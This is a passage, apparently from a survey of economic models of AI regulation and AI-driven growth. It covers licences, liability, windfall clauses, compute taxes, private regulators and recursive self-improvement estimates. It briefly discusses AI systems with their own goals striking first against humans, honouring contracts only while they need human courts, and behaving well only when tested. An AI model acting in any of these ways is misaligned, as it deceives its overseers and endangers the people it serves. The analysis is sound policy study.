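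A follower can catch up faster when the two countries are similar. If it had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This complicates arms control, because countries of similar strength may find an equal treaty easier to accept but harder to enforce.

The model also suggests that a treaty limiting new chips as well as new AI systems would slow the clock, which runs because compute keeps growing. Each country would then have to trust the other's count of its own chips, and neither could easily measure improvements in algorithms. Inspections can also weaken the inspected country by revealing its secrets, much as Japan would have weakened itself by explaining its war plans. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not this loss of security. If the loss is large,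 even an inspection system that countries have the resources to run might be unacceptable.

### Bargaining with AI systems

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein apply similar reasoning to people and AI systems in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider AI systems that have their own goals and could seriously harm people, while people could shut them down. Each side then has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could change this by giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for breach. The two sides could begin with small trades, and the prospect of further trade would give each a reason to keep the peace. The main objection is that this protects people only while AI systems gain more from trading with them than from taking what they own. As the systems became more capable, people would be in the position of the declining state, and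 the right to accumulate property might speed up the shift. Even a system that honoured every contract while it depended on human courts would have no way to prove that it would keep doing so once it no longer needed them.

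## Designing rules for developers who know more than the regulator

Rival states have no court to enforce their promises, but a government can fine a developer at home, revoke its licence or close it down. However, the government usually doesn't know how much safety work the developer has done or what its tests found. The developer does know, and it has reason to make both sound good. Regulation is therefore a problem for mechanism design.

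### A menu of licences

Suppose a regulator licenses AI systems for either wide or limited release. Some developers have a safe system and others a risky one, and only the developer knows which it has. The table shows what each licence is worth to each type of developer, in billions of dollars before any fee. Both licences are worth less to a developer with a risky system because it expects to lose customers and pay damages after accidents.

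| Licence | Safe developer | Risky developer |
|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 9 | 4 |
| Limited release | 4 | 2 |

A risky system would also cause $20 billion of harm to other people if released widely, and $1 billion if released on a limited scale. The regulator therefore wants safe developers to take the wide licence and risky ones to take the limited licence.

If both licences are free, every developer claims to be safe. But suppose the regulator charges 7 billion for the wide licence and 2 billion for the limited one. A risky developer would lose 3 billion on the wide licence, so it takes the limited one and breaks even. A safe developer clears 2 billion with either, so it is willing to take the wide one. (Slightly lower fees would turn these ties into strict preferences.)

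The regulator can't charge more than this. A risky developer wouldn't buy the limited licence for more than 2 billion, and a safe developer would gain by posing as a risky one if the wide licence cost more than 7 billion. If the regulator could tell which developer was safe, it would charge that developer 9 billion. The 2 billion difference is an information rent, the surplus the regulator must leave to the better-informed party. The regulator could avoid it by offering only the wide licence at 9 billion, but that would shut out the risky developer's limited product, which is worth more than the harm it does.

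The revelation principle, which Allan Gibbard and Roger Myerson developed in the 1970s, makes it easier to tell whether a cleverer scheme, such as an auction or a long questionnaire, could do better. If any set of rules achieves an outcome, the regulator can also achieve it by asking developers what they know, under a rule that makes honesty their best answer. To build that rule, the regulator promises to pick the option that a developer of the reported type would have picked under the original rules. A lie would then only get the developer an option it would have passed over. So if no truthful rule achieves a goal, no other scheme can. But developers must believe the promise, since one that admits its system is risky has to trust the regulator not to break it and shut the system down.

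The regulator in this example needs to see how widely each developer releases its system and to know roughly what each licence is worth to each type, but it doesn't need to see the risk. The menu works only because wide release is worth less to the risky developer. If accidents cost that developer nothing, or if it saved money by skipping safety work, any fee that deterred it would deter the safe developer too. A developer that wrongly believes its system is safe will also choose the wide licence.

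### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes. In principle, the developer then weighs that harm in its own decisions, so the regulator doesn't have to judge safety in advance. But a company can't pay more in damages than it has.

Suppose a developer has $100 billion and could cause $1 trillion of harm. Cutting the probability of that harm by one percentage point is worth $10 billion to society but only $1 billion to the developer, which can lose at most the $100 billion it has. If the safety work costs $3 billion, society would gain from it but the developer won't pay for it. Raising the damages doesn't help once they exceed what the developer owns.

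Compulsory insurance could close the gap. Suppose the developer must buy cover for the full trillion. An insurer that can measure the risk would charge about 50 billion for a risk of 5 percent and 40 billion for a risk of 4 percent. The safety work now saves the developer 10 billion in premiums, so the developer spends the 3 billion on it. A developer that can't afford the premium doesn't release its system, which is the right result if the system is worth less than its expected harm.

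However, if the insurer, like the regulator, can't see how careful each developer is, it must charge them all the same premium. A fully insured developer then gains nothing from safety work and may be less careful than an uninsured one, which could lose its own $100 billion. The insurer would also need a trillion dollars, and a court would have to establish whose system caused the damage. The developer would have to pay before deployment for a catastrophe that would leave nobody to collect damages, as in Tan's model of pre-emption.

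### Testing combined with liability

Developers may not know how dangerous a system is until they test it. In the 2023 working paper *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles study systems whose harm to outsiders is uncertain. They find that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing is enough to produce the best outcome for society. But when tests are cheap, combining mandatory testing with liability comes close to that outcome, even if developers can't pay for all the harm they cause.

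An example shows why the combination works. A system would earn its developer $20 billion, but it has a 5 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it would do $1 trillion of damage. The developer has $100 billion. A $6 billion test would reveal whether the system is harmful.

- Under liability alone, the developer expects 15 billion if it releases the system untested (20 minus 5 percent of 100). It expects 13 billion if it tests first and releases only a harmless system (95 percent of 20, minus 6). It therefore skips the test.
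- Under mandatory testing alone, it runs the test but releases the system whatever the result, because it bears none of the harm.
- Under both, a developer that learns its system is harmful would earn 20 billion by releasing it and lose 100 billion, so it holds the system back.

The developer's 100 billion stake is too small to make it test voluntarily but large enough to make it act on a clear result. If the result is unclear, the developer's interests can again conflict with society's. For example, if the test leaves a 10 percent chance of harm, the developer still expects to gain 10 billion from release, while society expects to lose 80 billion.

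With liability in place, the regulator doesn't have to see the test result, but it does have to check that the test was serious. Otherwise a developer that prefers not to know can choose a test that is unlikely to find anything.

### Pledging the windfall

Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give away much of any extraordinary profit from AI. This shrinks the prize for winning, whereas liability raises the cost of a disaster. The clause was originally meant to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack add it to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's contest model and find that it can also remove the reason to race.

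In that model, a firm with enmity e values a rival's safe success at 1 − e and its own at 1. Let all firms pledge a share τ of the prize to good causes. A second number, d, measures how much they mind the donation. At d = 0 they value donated money as much as their own profit, and at d = 1 they think it as bad as a disaster. If the winner's AI is safe with probability s, the payoffs are:

Winner: (1 − τd)s

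Losers: [(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)]s

If firms pledge the whole windfall, τ is 1 and a firm's payoff is (1 − d)s whether it wins or loses. It therefore cares only about how safe the winner is. Cutting its own safety can never help it, so every firm chooses full safety. The proof holds for any number of firms, however evenly matched they are.

Firms may even gain by signing. Bova and colleagues' main example has two firms, enmity of 0.5 and skills ranging from 0 to 2. The firms sign before they know their skills but learn everyone's skill before they choose how safe to be. Without a clause, the formulas give a disaster risk of 23 percent and an expected payoff of 0.58 for each firm. A full pledge removes the risk and gives each firm 1 − d, so both gain if d is below about 0.42. With five firms, the risk without a clause is 45 percent and the limit on d rises to 0.67, so firms can gain from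 signing even if they would rather see a rival win than give the money away.

Smaller pledges help less. If d is 0.2, pledging half the prize lowers the two firms' risk from 23 to 13 percent.

Bova and colleagues also argue that firms would rarely want to leave a clause they had signed, but their own formulas don't support this in the two-firm example. A firm that turns out to be far ahead would have been fully safe anyway, so the pledge costs it money and brings it nothing. If d is 0.3, the leader would prefer no clause whenever it would have chosen a safety level above 70 percent without one, which happens 68 percent of the time. The clause must therefore bind firms before they know who is ahead.

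The clause holds up better in dangerous races. If enmity is 1 and skills range from 0 to 0.5, the leader's safety never exceeds 50 percent without a clause, so even the leader wants to keep it. Renegotiation can also help. When d is 0.2, a leader that would otherwise choose 60 percent safety needs to pledge only 45 percent of the prize to make full safety worthwhile, and its payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.91.

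A windfall clause requires information only about profits, not safety. But every serious competitor must sign, and somebody must be able to make the winner pay. Bova and colleagues admit that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. It might also gain rewards that never appear in its accounts, such as political power.

### The price of compute

Governments can also change what development costs by taxing chips or subsidising their use. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who divide the compute they buy between performance and safety. Let X be the compute for performance and Y the compute for safety. Then performance p and safety s are

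p = BXᵝ

s = AYᵅ/pᶿ

where s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety and performance. The exponents α and β measure how strongly each responds to extra compute, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute increases safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

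The same tax can lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending on θ. Suppose a tax makes developers halve the compute they use for safety and for performance, α and β are both 0.5, and each developer starts with a disaster risk of 20 percent. If θ is 2, each developer's risk falls to 15 percent, because the weaker system is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, it rises to 23 percent, because the lost safety work outweighs the benefit of a weaker system. The evidence on how safety improves with compute comes from a few benchmarks and may not apply to catastrophes.

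Subsidies are just as hard to target. If a subsidy makes compute cheap enough for one developer, its rivals can't compete and it can spend freely on safety, so the risk falls almost to zero. But a smaller subsidy can increase the risk. The result for large subsidies also assumes that developers want only to win. A developer that valued more capable systems for their own sake would use some of the cheap compute to build them.

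Subsidising the more careful developer is not always best either. Its rival may cut corners to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for this. If only the winner's system is dangerous, subsidising the developer that thinks safety is harder to achieve helps when the other thinks it is very easy, but can backfire when they disagree only a little. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically at many settings but did not prove them.

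To set a uniform tax well, the regulator must see who buys compute and know whether θ is above the threshold. To target a subsidy well, it must also know how productive each developer is and what each one believes about safety. In the model, the regulator knows all this. Even then, the regulator can't make a developer use subsidised compute for safety, since the same chips can be used for ordinary work. It could subsidise only safety work, but developers will relabel ordinary work as safety research unless inspectors can tell the two apart.

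### Private regulators with public licences

Few governments employ enough people who can make such judgements. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments license private companies to make them. (Clark works at Anthropic, which would be subject to such rules.) The government would set the required outcomes, and every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and would lose their licences if the developers they oversee didn't achieve those outcomes.

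In one of their examples, the outcome is high confidence that a model can't help terrorists make biological weapons. A government panel of experts licenses companies that attack models to find weaknesses, and regularly re-examines the companies' methods.

The danger is that developers will hire whichever regulator is most lenient. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the American oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They blame both failures on governments that did too little to oversee those they relied on. The government must therefore measure outcomes itself, which it can do for car accidents but not for catastrophes that haven't happened. Hadfield and Clark also concede that two or three developers could hardly sustain several competing regulators, and few companies build frontier systems.

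How the government pays private regulators matters too. In Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, a regulator can be careful, at an extra cost of 1, or careless, in which case it catches nobody. Developers see which kind they have. In the important case, they behave safely under a careful regulator and unsafely under a careless one. If the government offers 1.2, the regulator's payoffs are:

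| Payment rule | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Paid only for catching unsafe developers | −1 | 0 |
| Paid unless it misses an unsafe developer | 0.2 | 0 |

A bounty for catching offenders seems efficient, but a careful regulator deters the offences and so never collects it. Under the second rule, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, the government pays for deterrence. Careful regulation is then worthwhile if the payment g satisfies

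g > c/(1 − p²)

where c is the extra cost of being careful and p is the chance that a careless regulator detects an unsafe developer. If p were 0.5 instead of 0, the payment would have to be above 1.33.

The model assumes that the government always discovers what a regulator has missed. If it discovers only one miss in ten, a careless regulator usually keeps its money, so the payment must exceed ten times the extra cost of careful work. Discovering a miss after it has led to a catastrophe is too late, so the government would have to test regulators in advance, for instance by giving them a system with a hidden danger and seeing whether they find it.

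Strict regulators can also slow developers down when the risk is low. Bova and colleagues find that a detection rate of about 60 percent gives the best balance in their main setting. But they measure welfare there only by the developers' payoffs. If a disaster would also harm other people, the best rate would be higher.

### Rules that make unsafe developers stay away

A regulator might not have to identify unsafe developers if it can make them expect a loss from entering the market. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when this is possible. In their model, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on how its system performs. The regulator sees only this performance, not how the system works inside.

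Suppose the fee is 15 and a licence is worth 250 to a provider that passes a test and nothing to one that fails. Entering is then profitable only for a provider with more than a 6 percent chance of passing, since 6 percent of 250 is 15. If the regulator can design a test that non-compliant providers pass at most 6 percent of the time and compliant ones pass more than 6 percent of the time, only compliant providers will choose to enter.

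Singh and colleagues prove that such a rule exists if and only if the performance patterns that count as non-compliant form a closed, convex set. Closure is a technical condition about borderline cases. Convexity means that any random mixture of two non-compliant systems must also be non-compliant.

Many sensible rules violate this condition. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Suppose one model refuses all the forbidden questions but also 8 percent of the legitimate ones, while a second refuses 92 percent of the forbidden questions and none of the legitimate ones. Each model fails one requirement. But a provider that picks one at random for each question refuses 96 percent of the forbidden questions and 4 percent of the legitimate ones,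 so it passes both.

A regulator that excluded this provider would also have to exclude an honest one whose single model scored 96 and 4, because their results look the same. This may not matter for everyday harms, since the mixture gives bad answers no more often than the single model. It matters more if someone wants just one dangerous answer, because they can keep asking until the laxer model gives it.

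A single weighted score would avoid the problem, because a mixture's score always lies between the scores of its parts. But it would also let a provider make up for weak refusals of dangerous questions by being more helpful with harmless ones.

The theorem also assumes that performance reveals what the regulator cares about. A system that behaved well whenever it was tested would produce the same test results as a safe one, and no combination of fees and licences could separate them. The model further assumes that each provider decides independently whether entry is profitable, but a developer in a race might accept a loss on its licence to reach transformative AI first.

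### Incumbents and regulatory capture

Critics often object that AI regulation protects large companies from small ones. In the models it can, and in some of them this protection is how a rule reduces risk. Jensen and colleagues compare subsidies for two developers when one is twice as productive as the other. If capability makes safety moderately harder, the best policy is to help the stronger developer, since a leader with a weak rival can be careful without losing its lead. Consolidation reduces risk in the contest models for a similar reason. If capability makes safety much harder, the best policy is no subsidy at all. If it barely makes safety harder and every developer's system is dangerous, helping the weaker developer is better than helping the stronger one. So a policy that helps incumbents can be either good or bad for safety. Their model has no entry or exit, however, so it leaves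 out anything that newcomers would have contributed.

In Singh and colleagues' model, a rule succeeds only if compliant providers stay in the market. A flat fee of 15 fails if a newcomer's licence could never be worth more than 12, however safe its system is. But how well a fee deters unsafe providers depends on its size relative to the licence's value, so a fee of 0.72 would keep the threshold for this newcomer at 6 percent. This suggests that the regulator can charge small developers less without attracting unsafe ones, although testing costs may not shrink in the same way.

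Regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the body that is supposed to control them, is harder to prevent. Hadfield and Clark list lobbying, campaign money, shared professional networks and the regulator's dependence on industry information as routes to capture. Private regulators add another weak point because they need the developers' business. But a government may have only five or ten regulators to watch instead of a thousand companies, and competing regulators have reason to expose each other's cheating. For frontier AI, there are only a handful of developers, so private regulators would do little to reduce the number of organizations a government has to watch. Hadfield and Clark also accept that their design can't help if a government is unwilling to restrain companies that give it a lead over other countries.

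## Growth models: how much AI could speed up the economy

The models discussed so far take the prize for building advanced AI as given. Forecasts of its size range from a few percent of extra output by 2040 to growth of 30 percent a year by then.

AI enters growth models in two ways. It can perform tasks that people do now, and it can produce the ideas that make everyone more productive.

### The tasks left to people

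Suppose machines take over half of the tasks in an economy. If they produce M in each of their tasks and people produce H in each of theirs, total output is

Y = [½M^ρ + ½H^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Economists call this a constant-elasticity function because σ stays the same however much of each input the economy uses. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

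Y = 1/(0.5/M + 0.5/H)

When M and H are both 1, output is 1. Raising M to 10 raises output to 1.82, and raising M to 100 raises it to 1.98. Even with unlimited M, output only doubles, because the tasks left to people limit the total.

The ceiling depends heavily on σ and on how many tasks the machines can do:

| Elasticity σ | Highest output, half of tasks automated | Highest output, 90% automated |
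|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 10,000 |
| 1 or more | No ceiling | No ceiling |

In these figures, the amount of human work in each remaining task is fixed. If all the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, H would also double in the first case, and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would be 4 instead of 2.

Continued automation raises the ceiling on output. Suppose σ is 0.5, machines are unlimited, and they take over 5 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. Output then grows by about 5 percent a year, or 11 percent if all the displaced workers move to the tasks that remain. Both rates are fast by historical standards, but growth doesn't accelerate.

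*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) connects this result to economist William Baumol's "cost disease". As some things become cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on what stays expensive. Growth then depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". If software makes up 2 percent of the economy and σ is 0.5, unlimited free software raises output by only about 2 percent.

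### Weak links in the American economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply a model of this kind, with an elasticity below 1, to American data. They estimate that within individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. At 3 points a year, a machine that starts out as productive as a worker is about 80 percent more productive after 20 years. Most of the benefit from automating a task comes from this faster improvement, so the benefit arrives slowly.

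A summary of their talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes about half of past economic growth to automation, though the numbers are still preliminary. An earlier abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), put the productivity gap at 5 points or more on a slightly different measure.

Jones and Tonetti's simulations show modest gains for a long time. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes results in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, every kind of machine improves as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, who reports this scenario in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30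 percent by then because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

### The production of ideas

Research can change growth itself. Let A be the level of technology and R the research effort. A standard equation is

growth rate of A = A^(φ−1) R^λ

The exponent λ is below 1 if extra researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. λ is 0.5 in Gan's model, where quadrupling compute doubles the pace of progress. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is below 1, the same effort yields slower growth as technology advances, because good ideas become harder to find.

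Steady growth then requires ever more research. The growth rate stays constant only if the rise in R^λ offsets the fall in A^(φ−1), which happens when A grows λ/(1 − φ) times as fast as R. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.2, the returns are 0.75.

Research effort has grown mostly because companies and governments hired more people. Now suppose that AI systems do the research, and that better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. Research effort then rises in step with A, and the equation becomes

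growth rate of A = A^(φ−1+λ)

If λ is greater than 1 − φ, or equivalently if the returns to research, λ/(1 − φ), exceed 1, the exponent is positive and every advance makes the next one come faster. In the equation, A then reaches infinity in a finite time. This is impossible in reality, so some limit outside the equation must stop A's growth first.

The next table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of A takes one year. Ten doublings improve technology about a thousandfold.

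| Returns to research | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14.5 years | 53 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 16 days | 3.3 years |

### Experiments and chips

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose research effort combines thinking and experiments with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and thinking has a share a. If only thinking rises in step with A, acceleration requires a times the returns to exceed 1, rather than the returns alone. If a is one half, the returns must exceed 2.

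If the elasticity is below 1, the bottleneck returns. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited AI researchers sharing a fixed number of experiments would only double research effort. Experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and the final training of its models used only 10 percent. Better algorithms might reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would loosen the limit. But if researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the largest models, experiments will grow as the models do.

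Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well researchers can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. A cheap alternative would be to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

A lack of chips for training could also stop the loop. Some new algorithms help only large models, so a developer that stopped adding compute might soon run out of improvements it could use. But researchers may have found those algorithms because developers kept building larger models. If compute stayed fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit smaller models.

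A separate difficulty is that a thousand AI systems working in parallel may achieve less than one team working a thousand times as long, because some results must come before others. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* examines this problem. Running AI researchers faster would help more than running more of them.

### Estimates of the returns to research

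The usual way to estimate the returns is to divide the past growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. In industries from farming to semiconductors, φ has been well below 1. For AI algorithms, the estimates differ several-fold, as the range that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect makes clear. Algorithmic efficiency here means how little compute it takes to train a model of given ability. If research effort triples every year, their figures imply these returns:

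| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training, 2024 estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold each year, and nobody outside the companies knows how much each one spent on staff, experiments and running AI systems for research. If effort only doubled each year, the returns in the middle row would be 1.6 instead of 1.

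Two papers from Forethought, a research organisation, are on the optimistic side of this range. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that software probably improves faster than research effort grows, which would put the returns above 1. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 50 percent that better software alone could sustain acceleration, compared with about 65 percent for better chip technology alone and 80 percent for producing more chips alone. These are researchers' judgements, and the spread in the table suggests how little the data constrain them.

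### When output pays for more research

AI can also speed up progress by making the economy richer, since a richer economy can buy more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study both loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, growth becomes explosive when the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

A simpler example, with formulas that are not theirs, shows how the loops add up. Suppose machines account for a share m of production and a share f of research, measured by cost, with an elasticity of 1 throughout. Doubling the number of machines raises output by m doublings directly. It also adds f doublings of research effort, which yield rf doublings of technology, where r is the returns to research. If

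m + rf > 1

a doubling of machines eventually pays for more than another doubling, so growth accelerates.

If machines do 40 percent of both production and research, and r is 1, the total is 0.8. If AI then takes over a sixth of the work people still do, both shares rise to 50 percent and the total reaches the threshold of 1. A small amount of automation can therefore have a very large effect. But if r is only 0.3, AI must take over about 62 percent of the work people still do to reach the threshold.

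In their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues use estimates for several sectors to calculate how much automation would lead to explosive growth. If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold is only 13 percent, and 8 percent is enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in computer hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production, because diminishing returns have been much weaker in hardware research. In one simulation, automating all of software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years.

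(One of the four authors, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research at the University of Virginia.)

The 13 percent and the six years both depend on an elasticity of 1, which rules out bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and consider bottlenecks important. They reply that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. They also point out that an economy just past the threshold might not show explosive growth for many decades.

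### Does the loop already sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would now keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and multiply three numbers:

- The returns to research, which they put at 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year.
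- The gain in capability from better algorithms, which is about 4.5 index points for each doubling of efficiency (6.5 points for each increase by a factor of e, or 2.72, the unit their formula uses).
- The extra research effort that each index point brings.

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. The first two numbers multiply to 6.5, so each index point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency also doubles research effort, which is the feedback built into the equation for ideas.

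To estimate the third number, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding tool in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff surveyed about another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, said it made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency would then add only about 50 percent to research effort, which is below the threshold for the loop. Reaching the threshold would have required staff to become almost twelve times as productive.

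Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. The figure also describes the staff's own tasks, and labour is only part of research. Both points imply a weaker loop.

Other doubts, by contrast, suggest that the loop may be closer to sustaining itself. The 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, it would be 17 percent a point, which is above the threshold. The average gain would also be enough if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year and the returns to research are 2.1, though not if staff had only become twice as productive. The finding that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but it depends on a survey answer and on returns that nobody has measured well.

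In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Such an acceleration may also be hard to see coming. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes AI self-improvement with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. That number can rise above 1 before anyone notices a change in the speed of AI progress, and progress can be very fast while the number is still below 1.

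An acceleration might also be short. Suppose a training run uses two kinds of algorithm, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that kind needs almost no compute, the other accounts for nearly all the compute used, and progress stalls. Some algorithms also have limits on how much they can improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. And AI might get much better at improving benchmark scores and software, where answers are easy to check, without getting much better at most other work. AI research could then speed up while the wider economy barely changed.

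### Measurements from inside the companies

AI companies have released much more information in 2026 than before about how they use AI in their own work. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude now writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the first version of the company's coding tool. Each engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared the decisions of Claude models in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time, compared with half the time for models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months.

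These figures show that the companies use AI heavily, but it is hard to work out from them how much faster research has become. AI may simply write longer programs, so more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, while the rest of the work takes as long as before, the researcher works only about 1.8 times as fast overall. The gain is smaller still if research is limited by experiments rather than staff time.

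Self-reports also vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, compared with the fourfold gain at Anthropic. In a 2025 study led by Joel Becker, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. Those tools are now out of date, but the study is a reason to prefer controlled trials to self-reports.

Direct tests give mixed results. Recent models beat people at some optimisation problems, even when the people get 8 to 40 hours, but they usually fail at complex debugging. In July 2026 METR compared how much people and AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model for a given amount of money. The agents quickly found cheap improvements but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People progressed more steadily, at about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. The agents' result comes from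 a single run on one problem, so it may not hold on other problems. But it suggests why a company could benefit greatly from using AI agents for research at first, and much less from adding more of them.

### What sceptics and proponents disagree about

Sceptics start from the tasks that AI will soon be able to do. Daron Acemoglu's 2025 calibration takes this approach, and Ruan describes its near-term productivity estimates as more modest than those of other growth models. The basic calculation multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the average cost saving. If companies use AI profitably in tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy, and it cuts the cost of those tasks by 20 percent, productivity rises by 1 percent. Anyone who forecasts a larger gain has to explain where the other savings will come from. Companies must also reorganise before they can use new technology well,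 and the time they need doesn't depend on how capable the technology is.

This calculation works best over a few years because it counts only the tasks that AI can perform at a given time, and leaves out later improvements and any effect of AI on research. Ruan attributes much of the difference between growth forecasts to assumptions about which tasks AI will cover and whether it will speed up innovation. A critic who expects AI to do most office work within ten years can accept the multiplication but still dispute the 5 percent figure.

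The case for explosive growth starts from the fact that factories can build more machines but not more workers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers AI that can flexibly replace human labour, so that investment could also expand the workforce. In standard growth models, doubling both workers and machines doubles output even if technology stands still. The larger workforce also does more research, which improves technology, so output more than doubles and can fund an even larger expansion. The same models account fairly well for economic history before modern times, when higher output supported a larger population and more people had more ideas. Higher output stopped leading to a larger population when richer families stopped having more children, but with AI it would again lead to a larger workforce.

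Both arguments are valid if their assumptions hold. They differ over the elasticity of substitution (σ) between machine work and the work people still do. If σ is 1 or more, limited automation can be enough to cause explosive growth. If σ is below 1, growth depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining human tasks. With σ at 0.5 and unlimited machines, growth of 13 percent a year requires machines to take over about 12 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, if displaced workers don't move to other tasks. Growth of 30 percent requires about 23 percent. Once machines can do everything, including physical work, a low σ no longer supports the sceptics' conclusion.

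Economists can look for evidence about the value of σ in spending data. When automated services become cheaper, their share of total spending falls if σ is below 1 and rises if it is above. But even a good estimate from the past might not apply to AI that can do work no earlier machine could. AI researchers also disagree about whether growth will be explosive. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, in August and September 2025, and found academics more sceptical than staff at the leading companies. The sample is small, and company staff may know more but also have more reason to believe in their work.

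The rewards from AI can be large enough to start a race even if the sceptics are right. In a world economy of $100 trillion, a 1 percent gain is worth $1 trillion a year, and a developer can also take business from other companies without adding to total output. AI could do serious harm even without explosive growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the harms forward, because AI must automate the vast majority of them to accelerate growth, while someone who wants to cause great damage may need to break only one. An AI system that is superhuman only at software could help an attacker break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

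## Growth models: wages, ownership and taxes

Even explosive growth could leave most people with lower pay. In models of automation, the value of output goes partly to workers as wages and partly to the owners of machines, and automation changes the split.

### Automation against investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into small tasks that machines take over in order of difficulty. This automation raises wages by increasing output, which makes the remaining human work more valuable, but it also lowers them by crowding displaced workers into fewer tasks, where each worker adds less. Investment in more machines then raises wages as long as some tasks still need people.

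Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and a machine does any automated task as fast as a worker. If there are K machines per worker and they can do a share f of the tasks, Korinek and Suh's formulas for output per worker and the wage become

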